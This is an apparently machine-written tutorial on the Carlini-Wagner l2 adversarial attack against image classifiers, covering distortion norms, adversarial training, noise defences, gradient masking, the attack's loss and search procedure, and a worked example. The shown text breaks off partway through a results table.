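# The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack against adversarially trained and randomized classifiers

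## Adversarial examples, distortion, and the two kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack searches for the smallest alteration, measured by Euclidean distance, that makes a neural network misclassify an image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced it along with two attacks that use other distance measures, and used all three to defeat defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The attack can also be used to measure robustness, since a classifier is robust if the smallest change that fools it is large. This measurement is reliable only if the attack found the smallest change.

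Two ways to harden a classifier are training it on adversarial examples (adversarial training) and adding random noise to its inputs during training, at test time, or both.

### Classifiers, labels and the attacker

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x contains 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The network computes one score per class from x. These scores are called logits and written Z(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities, F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ), which are all positive and add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest probability. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order,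 so this is also the class with the highest logit, and an attack can work on the logits directly.

An adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is a nearby image x′ = x + δ that the classifier labels incorrectly. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular class t that the attacker chooses. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks, and reported results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest one and a random one. They regarded an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of trying every target and keeping the closest adversarial example. The choice of target matters when comparing distances across papers, because the easiest target can never need a larger change than a random one.

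The usual assumption is that the attacker has "white-box" access, meaning they know the architecture, the weights and how the defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) ties this to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. The paper allows the defender a small secret, as long as the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise at each query meets these conditions, but a single fixed noise vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applies the same rule to randomized classifiers. The attacker may know that the noise is Gaussian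 with a standard deviation of 0.1, say, but not which values the next query will draw.

### Two ways to measure a change

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, include in their definition that an adversarial example should still resemble a valid input to a human. Nobody has a formula for that, so researchers use norms, which assign a length to the change δ. Two of them matter most for what follows:

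- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

Suppose an attack raises one value in an image by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the rest alone. The l2 norm of the change is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its l∞ norm is 0.04. The two norms are close because the attack changes only two values.

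The l2 and l∞ norms of a perturbation differ most when the change is spread evenly over the image. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 0.031, the l∞ norm is 0.031, but the l2 norm is 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.7. For an image with n values, the l2 norm is at least as large as the l∞ norm and at most √n times as large, and for CIFAR-10 √n is about 55. An l2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to one value, or of about 0.009 to all of them. A budget in one norm therefore has no equivalent in the other, and a classifier can do well under one and badly under the other.

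*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) attacked 20 hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 1,000 test images for each. Two came from the same software library, one trained against l2 perturbations and the other against l∞ perturbations. Each was more accurate than the other under the norm it was trained against. The l2-trained classifier kept 70.4% accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5 and 30.1% at an l∞ budget of 8/255. The l∞-trained classifier kept 58.6% and 51.5% at the same budgets.

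Papers also measure distortion in different units. An l∞ budget of "8" in older papers means 8 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 0.031 on the [0,1] scale. Athalye and colleagues normalize their l2 distances by the number of pixels, so their l2 budget of 0.005 is not comparable with the unnormalized Euclidean distances above.

### The smallest change, or the accuracy at a budget

Minimum-distortion attacks measure how small a change is enough to make the classifier err on a given image. For each image x, they look for the smallest ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) is wrong. Fixed-budget attacks measure how many images the classifier still gets right when the attacker may change each by at most some budget ε. They look for the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes the classifier's loss (its training error on that image) as large as possible. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-distortion attack that weighs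 the size of the change against progress towards a wrong label.

Minimum distortions are more informative than accuracy at a single budget, because the accuracy at every budget can be computed from them. Let d(x) be the distance at which the attack succeeded on image x, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier was wrong before the attack. The robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images with d(x) > ε.

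Say an attack on ten images returns l2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. Counting the distances above each budget gives the curve:

| l2 budget ε | Images with d(x) > ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0% |

A minimum-distortion attack fills the whole table in one run, while a fixed-budget attack fills one row per run. A binary search over ε for each image can recover the minimum distance from a fixed-budget attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *AttackBench* (2024) both search over budgets to compare the two kinds of attack directly.

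Papers often reduce the list to a mean or median distance instead (here about 0.65 either way), which is convenient but discards a lot of information. Two classifiers can have the same median even if one fails on many images at tiny distances and the other on none. A single budget also loses information, because two classifiers' curves can cross and their ranking then depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers at a range of l2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places.

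### Attacks bound robustness from above

An attack that succeeds at distance 0.6 proves that the true minimum distortion for that image is 0.6 or less, but a better attack might succeed at 0.3. The distance found by an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum distortion, and the robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A mathematical proof can provide a lower bound on the minimum distortion. If a proof shows that no change shorter than 0.2 alters the prediction, then 0.2 is a certified radius, and the true minimum for the image lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

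Some attacks give a looser upper bound than others. For one ImageNet classifier at an l2 budget of 3.0, Scionis and colleagues found 20.3% robust accuracy with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind a widely used public leaderboard. Their own set of minimum-distortion attacks, which used more computation, lowered this to 15.5%. Larger corrections have been common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one, even though almost all of the original papers had included attacks tailored to the defence.

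Proofs have been hard to get, though they would seem the better choice. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that verifying even modestly sized networks was often computationally intractable, and that the best defences without proofs appeared far more robust than those with them. A proof also usually covers only the images someone has checked.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

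Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. It starts from a random point inside the ball of radius ε around x. At each iteration, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the step leaves the ball, PGD projects the result back to the nearest point inside. Under l2, the step follows the gradient divided by its own length, and the projection shrinks the perturbation δ to length ε. Under l∞, the step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the projection clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images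 and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better within l∞ balls on the networks they had trained.

Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Mądry and colleagues replace each loss by its worst case within the budget:

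min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this min-max problem, the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the developer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, replaces the images with the altered versions, and updates the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Madry et al.

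Their 2017 CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at an l∞ budget of 8/255. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Robust accuracy has since improved. The best of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026 kept about 68% accuracy at the same l∞ budget, and the best under l2 kept 77.1% at a budget of 0.5.

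TRADES is a variant that makes the price adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of a classifier under attack into images it gets wrong anyway and images it gets right that lie too close to the boundary between classes. Their objective has one term for each:

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

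The left-hand term rewards correct predictions on clean images. The right-hand term penalizes the difference between the prediction at x and the prediction at the worst nearby point x′, whatever the true label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this term as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Raising 1/λ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 in one series of experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.031 rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network, they reached 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack.

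### Noise in training and at test time

The other kind of defence requires less computation. A developer adds random noise, typically Gaussian, to each training image, and the network learns to give the right label despite the noise. This noise-trained classifier is deterministic unless the developer also adds noise at test time, in which case it is randomized, because its output for a fixed image depends on the noise drawn.

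Adding noise during training may do little by itself. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 3,072 values has an l2 length of about 5.5, far more than an attack budget of 0.5. But that noise is spread over all directions, so its typical size along any fixed direction is only 0.1, while an attacker puts the whole budget into the worst direction. Random testing has the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

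Zhang and colleagues reimplemented a 2016 method that compares predictions on clean images with predictions on Gaussian-noised copies. Its accuracy was 94.64% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.15% under PGD at an l∞ budget of 0.031, which is close to no robustness. This result covers only one method at one l∞ budget, and it does not show how noise-trained classifiers perform at small l2 distances or when noise is also added at test time.

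### Gradient masking

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both follow gradients to find adversarial examples. A defence can make these gradients useless without removing any adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. The attack then stalls or moves in unhelpful directions and yields a large minimum distortion or none at all, so the classifier wrongly appears robust.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and concluded that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They circumvented six of the seven completely and the other partially. They distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients: operations with no usable derivative, very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode, and randomness at test time, which makes the gradient from a single draw a poor estimate of the true gradient.

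Several symptoms indicate gradient masking. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, or attacks without gradient access may beat attacks that have it. Random search may find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. A larger distortion budget may fail to raise the success rate, or an attack with no distortion limit may still fail on some images, which should be impossible because the attacker can replace the image outright. Athalye and colleagues believed that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not mask gradients, and their attacks did not refute its claims. However, Carlini and colleagues warn that adversarial training with a weak one-step attack can itself cause masking. Noise at test time falls under the third cause, so an attack that works on an ordinary network may need several draws of the noise per step before its failure counts as evidence of robustness.

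## How the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack works

Given an image x and a target class t, the attack has to find the shortest change that makes the classifier output t and still leaves a valid image:

minimize ‖δ‖₂ such that C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Gradient descent, which lowers a function by taking small steps against its gradient, cannot solve this problem directly. The predicted label C jumps at the boundary between two classes and is constant everywhere else, so its gradient gives no direction for a step. A gradient step can also push a pixel value below 0 or above 1. Carlini and Wagner turn the condition on the label into a penalty and use a change of variables to remove the condition on the pixels.

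### From a constraint to a penalty

The penalty needs a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, so that f(x + δ) ≤ 0 means the same as C(x + δ) = t. The attack can then add f to the quantity it minimizes:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) such that x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

The positive trade-off constant c sets the weight of f relative to the squared distance. Squaring the distance helps the descent because ‖δ‖₂² has gradient 2δ everywhere, while ‖δ‖₂ has no gradient at δ = 0, where the search starts. The shorter of two perturbations also has the smaller squared length, so squaring preserves their order.

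Szegedy and colleagues had already used a penalty of this kind in 2013, when they first reported adversarial examples in neural networks. They minimized c · ‖δ‖₂² plus the network's cross-entropy loss, −log F(x + δ)ₜ. Carlini and Wagner kept the general form and tested which f, which treatment of the pixel limits and which c gave the shortest perturbations. They note that for some c the penalized problem has the same solution as the original one. That value differs from image to image and is not known in advance, so the attack has to search for it.

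### The margin loss

The f that they settled on is the margin loss:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The expression before the comma is the logit gap, the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. Suppose a network gives logits of 7 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for ship, and the target is ship. The gap is 7 − 1 = 6. Raising the ship logit or lowering the cat logit by 1 reduces it to 5. When the gap is zero, the target's logit ties with the highest of the others, and when it is negative, the network outputs the target.

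Carlini and Wagner give only this targeted form. The untargeted form that attack libraries use replaces the target with the correct label y and reverses the subtraction:

f(x′) = max( Z(x′)ᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Z(x′)ᵢ , −κ )

For a cat image with the logits above, the untargeted gap is 7 − 4 = 3, and the descent moves the image towards dog. But the class with the smallest logit gap is not always the nearest. Suppose class A's logit is 1 below the correct class's, and the gap closes at a rate of 5 per unit of distance, so the boundary with A is 0.2 away. Class B's logit is 2 below, but its gap closes at a rate of 20 in a direction at right angles to A's, so its boundary is 0.1 away. The untargeted loss depends only on the smaller gap, so the descent moves towards A and finds an adversarial example at distance 0.2. Running the targeted attack on both classes and keeping the closer result gives a distance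 of 0.1, but takes twice as much computation.

#### Why the loss has a floor

With κ = 0, the margin loss f is the hinge function max(gap, 0). On the correct class's side of the boundary, f falls as the gap closes. On the far side, f is constant, so only the distance term has a gradient, and following it moves the image back towards x. The search therefore ends up close to the boundary, where the closest adversarial examples are. Without the floor at zero, the attack could keep lowering its objective by making the target more dominant, and with a large c it would stop well beyond the boundary.

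The hinge's abrupt corner is also useful because it keeps the slope at full strength up to the boundary. The slope of a squared hinge, max(gap, 0)², shrinks to zero at the boundary, where the distance term pulls hardest toward the original input. The minimum of the penalized objective would then fall slightly short of the boundary for every finite c.

#### Why the loss uses logits

A loss built on the target's probability, F(x′)ₜ, could also be chosen to be zero or negative when x′ is classified as the target, but its slope would change greatly during the search. In a two-class network, reducing the logit gap from 15 to 14 raises the target's probability from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Near the boundary, reducing the gap by the same amount, from 0.5 to −0.5, raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.62. A c large enough to get the search moving at the start is therefore far too large near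 the boundary. The logit gap falls by 1 in both cases, so a loss built on it can use a single c for the whole path.

Very large logits can make the gradient of the softmax output so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) attributes the apparent strength of that defence to such logits. The absolute values of a distilled network's logits summed to 482 per image on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

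#### Confidence

The confidence κ sets how far the loss f can fall. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other by 5, which makes the target e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the runner-up. At that point f stops driving the optimization, but the distance term continues to shorten the perturbation. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the optimization as stopping there, which is not strictly correct.

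A larger κ means a longer perturbation, so Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 to measure distortion. The resulting adversarial examples lie right at the boundary, so a slight further change can undo them. A higher κ is useful for transfer, where the attacker computes an adversarial example on one network and uses it against another. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and raised κ from 0 to 40. The share of examples that also fooled the second network rose roughly linearly until κ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network had been trained with defensive distillation, full transfer required κ = 40.

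κ is a difference between logits, so the same value can be a wide margin for one network and a trivial one for another. Foolbox, a software library of attacks, marks an example as adversarial only if it reaches the confidence set by κ, so distances measured with a positive κ overstate the minimum distortion.

### Keeping the pixels valid

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of keeping each pixel value between 0 and 1. The simplest, which they call projected gradient descent, clips every value back into the range after each step. It differs from the PGD attack of the same name because it projects onto the set of valid images and has no distortion budget. Clipping can interfere with optimizers that use momentum, which step along a running average of past gradients. If the average has been pushing a white pixel upwards for many steps, clipping returns the pixel to 1 each time but doesn't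 change the average. When the gradient reverses, the average still points upwards for a while, so the pixel stays at 1 even though lowering it would now help.

Clipped gradient descent lets the raw values x + δ go outside the range [0, 1] and clips them only inside the loss, by computing f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). This doesn't change the optimizer's variables, but a raw value can get stuck outside the range. For example, the network receives 1.0 whether the raw value is 1.2 or 1.3, so the derivative of f with respect to that value is zero. The gradient therefore doesn't indicate that lowering the value below 1 would improve the result.

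The third method, which became part of the published attack, expresses each pixel through a new variable w that can be any real number:

x′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so x′ᵢ always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998. With this substitution, the problem has no constraints left:

minimize over w: ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

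The attack starts from the original image by inverting the formula and setting wᵢ = arctanh(2xᵢ − 1). This is infinite for a pixel of exactly 0 or 1, such as the plain background of an MNIST digit. Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem by scaling with a number slightly larger than ½. *l2 attack*, a public adaptation of Carlini's code, achieves the same effect by replacing the 2 with 1.999999, so a pure white pixel starts at a w of about 7.25.

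The substitution makes black and white pixels change very slowly at first, because the derivative of x′ᵢ with respect to wᵢ is 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ), which approaches zero at both extremes. The derivative is 0.5 for mid-grey, 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99 and about a millionth for that white pixel.

### Descent, restarts and rounding

The attack minimizes over w with the Adam optimizer, which keeps running averages of each variable's gradient and squared gradient. Each step is the chosen step size multiplied by the average gradient and divided by the square root of the average squared gradient, so a variable with a consistently tiny gradient moves about as far per step as one with a large gradient. This partly makes up for the slow response of extreme pixels, but a white pixel that starts at a w of 7.25 still needs more than 500 steps of size 0.01 for its pixel value to fall to 0.98.

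Carlini and Wagner also tried standard gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. Both found solutions of the same quality as Adam's, but Adam was much faster. It came within 95% of the optimum in the first 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases, though they ran 10,000 for completeness.

Adam's first step moves every w by about the full step size, which can add up to a large perturbation on a high-dimensional image. On a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, a step size of 0.01 changes each of the 3,072 values by 0.005, giving a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.28. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only 0.17 on average for the easiest target on an unhardened CIFAR-10 network. The attack may therefore spend much of its run shortening a perturbation that was too long after one step, which is a reason to be wary of short runs and large step sizes.

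Descent can also end in a local minimum, where every small step makes the objective worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner reduce this risk, but do not eliminate it, by restarting from several random points. They draw these points uniformly from the ball around x whose radius r is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In thousands of dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so nearly every restart begins at a distance of about r from x, in a random direction.

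The result must still be converted to an image file, in which every value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and then round each value to the nearest level. One level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. An l2 distortion of 0.17 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would change each value by only 0.0031, so rounding can remove or enlarge much of the perturbation and make the attack fail. When rounding weakens an adversarial example, they repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time by whole levels, and they report that this search never failed. They measure all their success rates on images after rounding.

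### Choosing the trade-off constant

The gradient of the objective with respect to the image is the sum of two terms. The distance term contributes 2δ, which points away from x, so descending along it moves the image back towards x. The margin loss contributes c · ∇f, and descending along that moves the image towards the target. Only the margin loss has an effect at the start, when δ is zero, and the pull back towards x gets stronger as the perturbation grows.

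If c is too small, the push toward the boundary and the pull back toward the original image balance before the image reaches the boundary, and the attack fails. They balance at distance d when 2d = c‖∇f‖, so reaching a boundary at distance d requires a c of at least about 2d/‖∇f‖. If c is far above this value, the pull barely affects the early steps. They follow whichever direction lowers f most easily, even if the route is long, and can lead to a part of the boundary that is not the nearest. Carlini and Wagner call such steps overly greedy.

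To measure the effect of c, Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values produced larger perturbations. Their rule is to use the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In their tests, the resulting distortion was within 5% of that obtained by the same attack with the best c for each image in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. These figures measure how much distortion the rule for choosing c adds, but not how far the result with the best c is from the true minimum distortion.

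The attack finds the smallest working c by binary search, repeatedly trying the midpoint between a value that failed and a value that worked. (Wiyatno and colleagues describe starting at 10⁻⁴ and doubling c until it works, but Carlini and Wagner do this in their attacks for other distance measures and use binary search for l2.) Binary search assumes that if one c works, every larger one does too, which is plausible for a network but not certain. In case the assumption fails, an implementation can return the closest adversarial example found across all values of c.

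Searching for c multiplies the running time by the number of values tried. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, call the attack powerful but often much slower than others, and point out that fixing c speeds it up. But one fixed value will be too small for some images and needlessly large for others.

### The 2016 comparison of losses and pixel methods

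Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss by experiment. They tried seven versions of f with each of the three pixel methods on 1,000 random instances, using 20 steps of binary search over c and 10,000 Adam iterations for each value of c. The ranking of the losses was the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they published only the MNIST results. The table gives the mean l2 distortion with the tanh substitution, and the success rate in brackets. "Softplus" is log(1 + eᵍ), a smooth version of the hinge, where g is the gap.

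| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f₂: probability gap, hinge | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃: probability gap, softplus | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄: target probability short of 0.5, hinge | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f₅: logarithm of target probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
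| f₆: logit gap, hinge | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f₇: logit gap, softplus | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The means count only successful attacks. f₂ therefore appears to do best on the hardest targets, with a mean of 2.93, but it failed on 82% of them and presumably succeeded only on the easier ones. Among the losses that always succeeded, f₆ gave the shortest perturbations in every column, though f₅ and f₇ came within 7% of it. The margin loss is f₆ with the floor lowered from 0 to −κ.

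Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that the slope of probability losses changes. For the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, they followed the straight line from the image to its adversarial example and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For f₄, the value of c that worked averaged about 10⁶. They reported that the average gradient rose from 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a roughly 500,000-fold increase.

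This account fits f₂, f₃ and f₄ well but cross-entropy less well, although Carlini and Wagner name cross-entropy as the worst of the seven losses and attribute those gradients to it. In their table, cross-entropy always succeeded, while the three losses based on plain probabilities often failed. The gradient of −log F(x′)ₜ does not vanish when the probability is tiny, because the logarithm cancels the flattening and leaves approximately the gradient of the logit gap. The printed formulas also contain errors. The formula for f₁ has the wrong sign under the usual definition of cross-entropy, and f₅ takes the logarithm of 2F(x′)ₜ − 2, which is never positive. The obvious corrections would make f₁ and f₅ identical apart from a constant, so the difference between their results remains unexplained. The case for logits over plain probabilities is strong, but the case against cross-entropy rests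 on an experiment that the paper does not describe clearly enough to interpret.

The method of keeping pixels in the valid range mattered less. With f₆, the mean distortions for the easiest, random and hardest targets were 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 with tanh, and 1.95, 3.41 and 5.89 with clipping after each step. Clipping inside the loss was clearly worse, at 2.18, 4.11 and 7.50. The expected conflict between momentum and clipping after each step did not appear in these averages, even with Adam. The tanh substitution therefore contributes little to the attack's strength.

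### The algorithm step by step

The values in brackets are the defaults in Foolbox.

1. Choose the target class t and the confidence κ (0). Set the lower bound on c to 0, the upper bound to a very large number such as 10¹⁰, and c to its starting value (0.001).
2. Set w so that x′ equals the original image x, with extreme pixels moved in slightly, and reset Adam's running averages.
3. Compute x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), the logits Z(x′) and the objective ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′).
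4. If the network outputs t with a lead of at least κ, and x′ is closer to x than any earlier success, store x′.
5. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to w and take one Adam step (step size 0.01). Go back to step 3 until the iterations run out (10,000).
6. If any iteration succeeded, make the current c the new upper bound. Otherwise make it the new lower bound.
7. If no c has worked yet, multiply c by 10. Otherwise set c to the midpoint of the two bounds. Go back to step 2 until the search has tried its full number of values (9).
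8. Round the closest stored image to 256 levels, repair it if necessary, and return it with its distance from x. If no image succeeded for any c, report failure.

For an untargeted attack, only the loss and the test in step 4 change. Carlini and Wagner's full procedure also repeats the descent from random starting points. Foolbox has no setting for restarts or rounding.

Foolbox's defaults allow up to 90,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 200,000 in the 2016 comparison of losses. Other libraries allow far fewer. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* tries 5 values of c for 1,000 iterations each, with a step size of 0.005. The ARES library from thu-ml tries 4 values for 200 iterations each, or 800 steps, with a step size of 0.2. The maximum number of steps therefore varies by a factor of more than 100 between libraries, and a paper that names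 only the Carlini-Wagner attack leaves it unspecified. Papernot and colleagues warn that a high score against an attack may mean a robust model or a weak implementation, and they ask researchers to report the library version and every setting.

Early stopping is another setting to check. Foolbox enables it by default, and according to its documentation, this ends the inner search as soon as the attack finds an adversarial example. MindSpore's version instead checks at intervals whether the loss is still decreasing. The difference matters because the first adversarial example found in a run is often much farther from x than later ones.

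### A worked example

A model with two inputs and two classes is small enough to solve by hand. Let the logit of the correct class minus that of the other class be

g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5

and let the input be x = (0.5, 0.5). The gap is 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1, so the model classifies x correctly. The gradient of g is (3, 4) everywhere, with a length of √(9 + 16) = 5. Moving straight against the gradient closes the gap by 5 per unit of distance, so the minimum distortion is 1/5 = 0.2. The direction of that move is (−0.6, −0.8), and the nearest boundary point is (0.5 − 0.12, 0.5 − 0.16) = (0.38, 0.34). As a check, 3 × 0.38 + 4 × 0.34 = 2.5, which makes the gap zero.

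The penalized objective should lead to the same point. Any movement sideways adds distance without closing the gap, so it is enough to consider moves of length s in the best direction. With κ = 0, the objective is

s² + c · max(1 − 5s, 0)

Before the boundary, where s < 0.2, the objective's derivative is 2s − 5c, which is zero at s = 2.5c. If c is less than 0.08, this point is before the boundary, so the objective has its minimum there and the attack fails. With c = 0.04, the minimum is at s = 0.1 and the remaining gap is 0.5. If c is more than 0.08, the derivative is negative all the way to the boundary. Beyond the boundary, the objective is just s², which increases with s. The minimum is therefore at s = 0.2, the point (0.38, 0.34), however large c is. The threshold agrees with the formula 2d/‖∇f‖ = 2 × 0.2/5 = 0.08.

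The pixel limits have no effect here because both coordinates stay well inside the range from 0 to 1. In terms of w, the attack starts at (0, 0) and ends at about (−0.245, −0.332).

With κ = 1, the loss would keep falling until the wrong class led by 1. The attack would have to close a total gap of 2, the distortion would double to 0.4, and the threshold for c would rise to 0.16.

A binary search that starts at c = 0.01 fails, tries 0.1, succeeds, and then narrows the interval between the two:

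| Try | c | Distance at the minimum | Gap left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.875 | fails |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | works |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.1375 | 0.3125 | fails |
| 4 | 0.0775 | 0.1938 | 0.0313 | fails |
| 5 | 0.08875 | 0.2 | 0 | works |
| 6 | 0.08313 | 0.2 | 0 | works |
| 7 | 0.08031 | 0.2 | 0 | works |
| 8 | 0.07891 | 0.1973 | 0.0137 | fails |
| 9 | 0.07961 | 0.1990 | 0.0049 | fails |

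After nine tries, the threshold must lie between 0.0796 and 0.0803, but the search already had the right answer at the second try. This model's boundary is a straight line, so every c above the threshold leads to the same point. On a network with curved boundaries, different values of c can lead to different points, and later tries may find a closer one.

The table assumes that the optimizer finds the exact minimum for each c, but a real run takes finite steps. Plain gradient descent on δ with a step size of 0.01 and c = 0.1 first crosses the boundary at step 80, at a distance of 0.2003. With c = 10, the first step has a length of 0.5 and lands at (0.2, 0.1), far beyond the boundary. The hinge is flat there, so the distance term shortens the perturbation by 2% per step, to 0.2014 after another 45 steps. An attack that stopped at its first success would have reported a distortion of 0.5, although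 the minimum is 0.2.

The scale of the logits also affects the search. Dividing both logits by 1,000 doesn't change the predicted labels or the minimum distortion, but it raises the threshold for c from 0.08 to 80. A search limited to four values that starts at 0.01 and multiplies by 10 tries only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. For all four, the minimum of the objective is at most 0.025 from x, while the nearest adversarial example is 0.2 away, so the search would report that the attack failed. Foolbox's nine values, which can go up to 100,000, would include one that works.

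## How close the attack comes to the smallest distortion

The best earlier l2 attack was DeepFool. It treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the nearest point at which that linear model would change its label, and moves there. It repeats this until the real network changes its label. On the two-input model above, DeepFool would reach the minimum of 0.2 in a single step because that model is linear. On a network with curved boundaries, DeepFool stops at the first adversarial example it reaches and doesn't try to shorten the perturbation.

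### The 2016 results

Carlini and Wagner ran their attack and their own version of DeepFool on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also used 1,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Both attacks succeeded on every image, and the table gives the mean l2 distortion.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
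| Carlini-Wagner, easiest target | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
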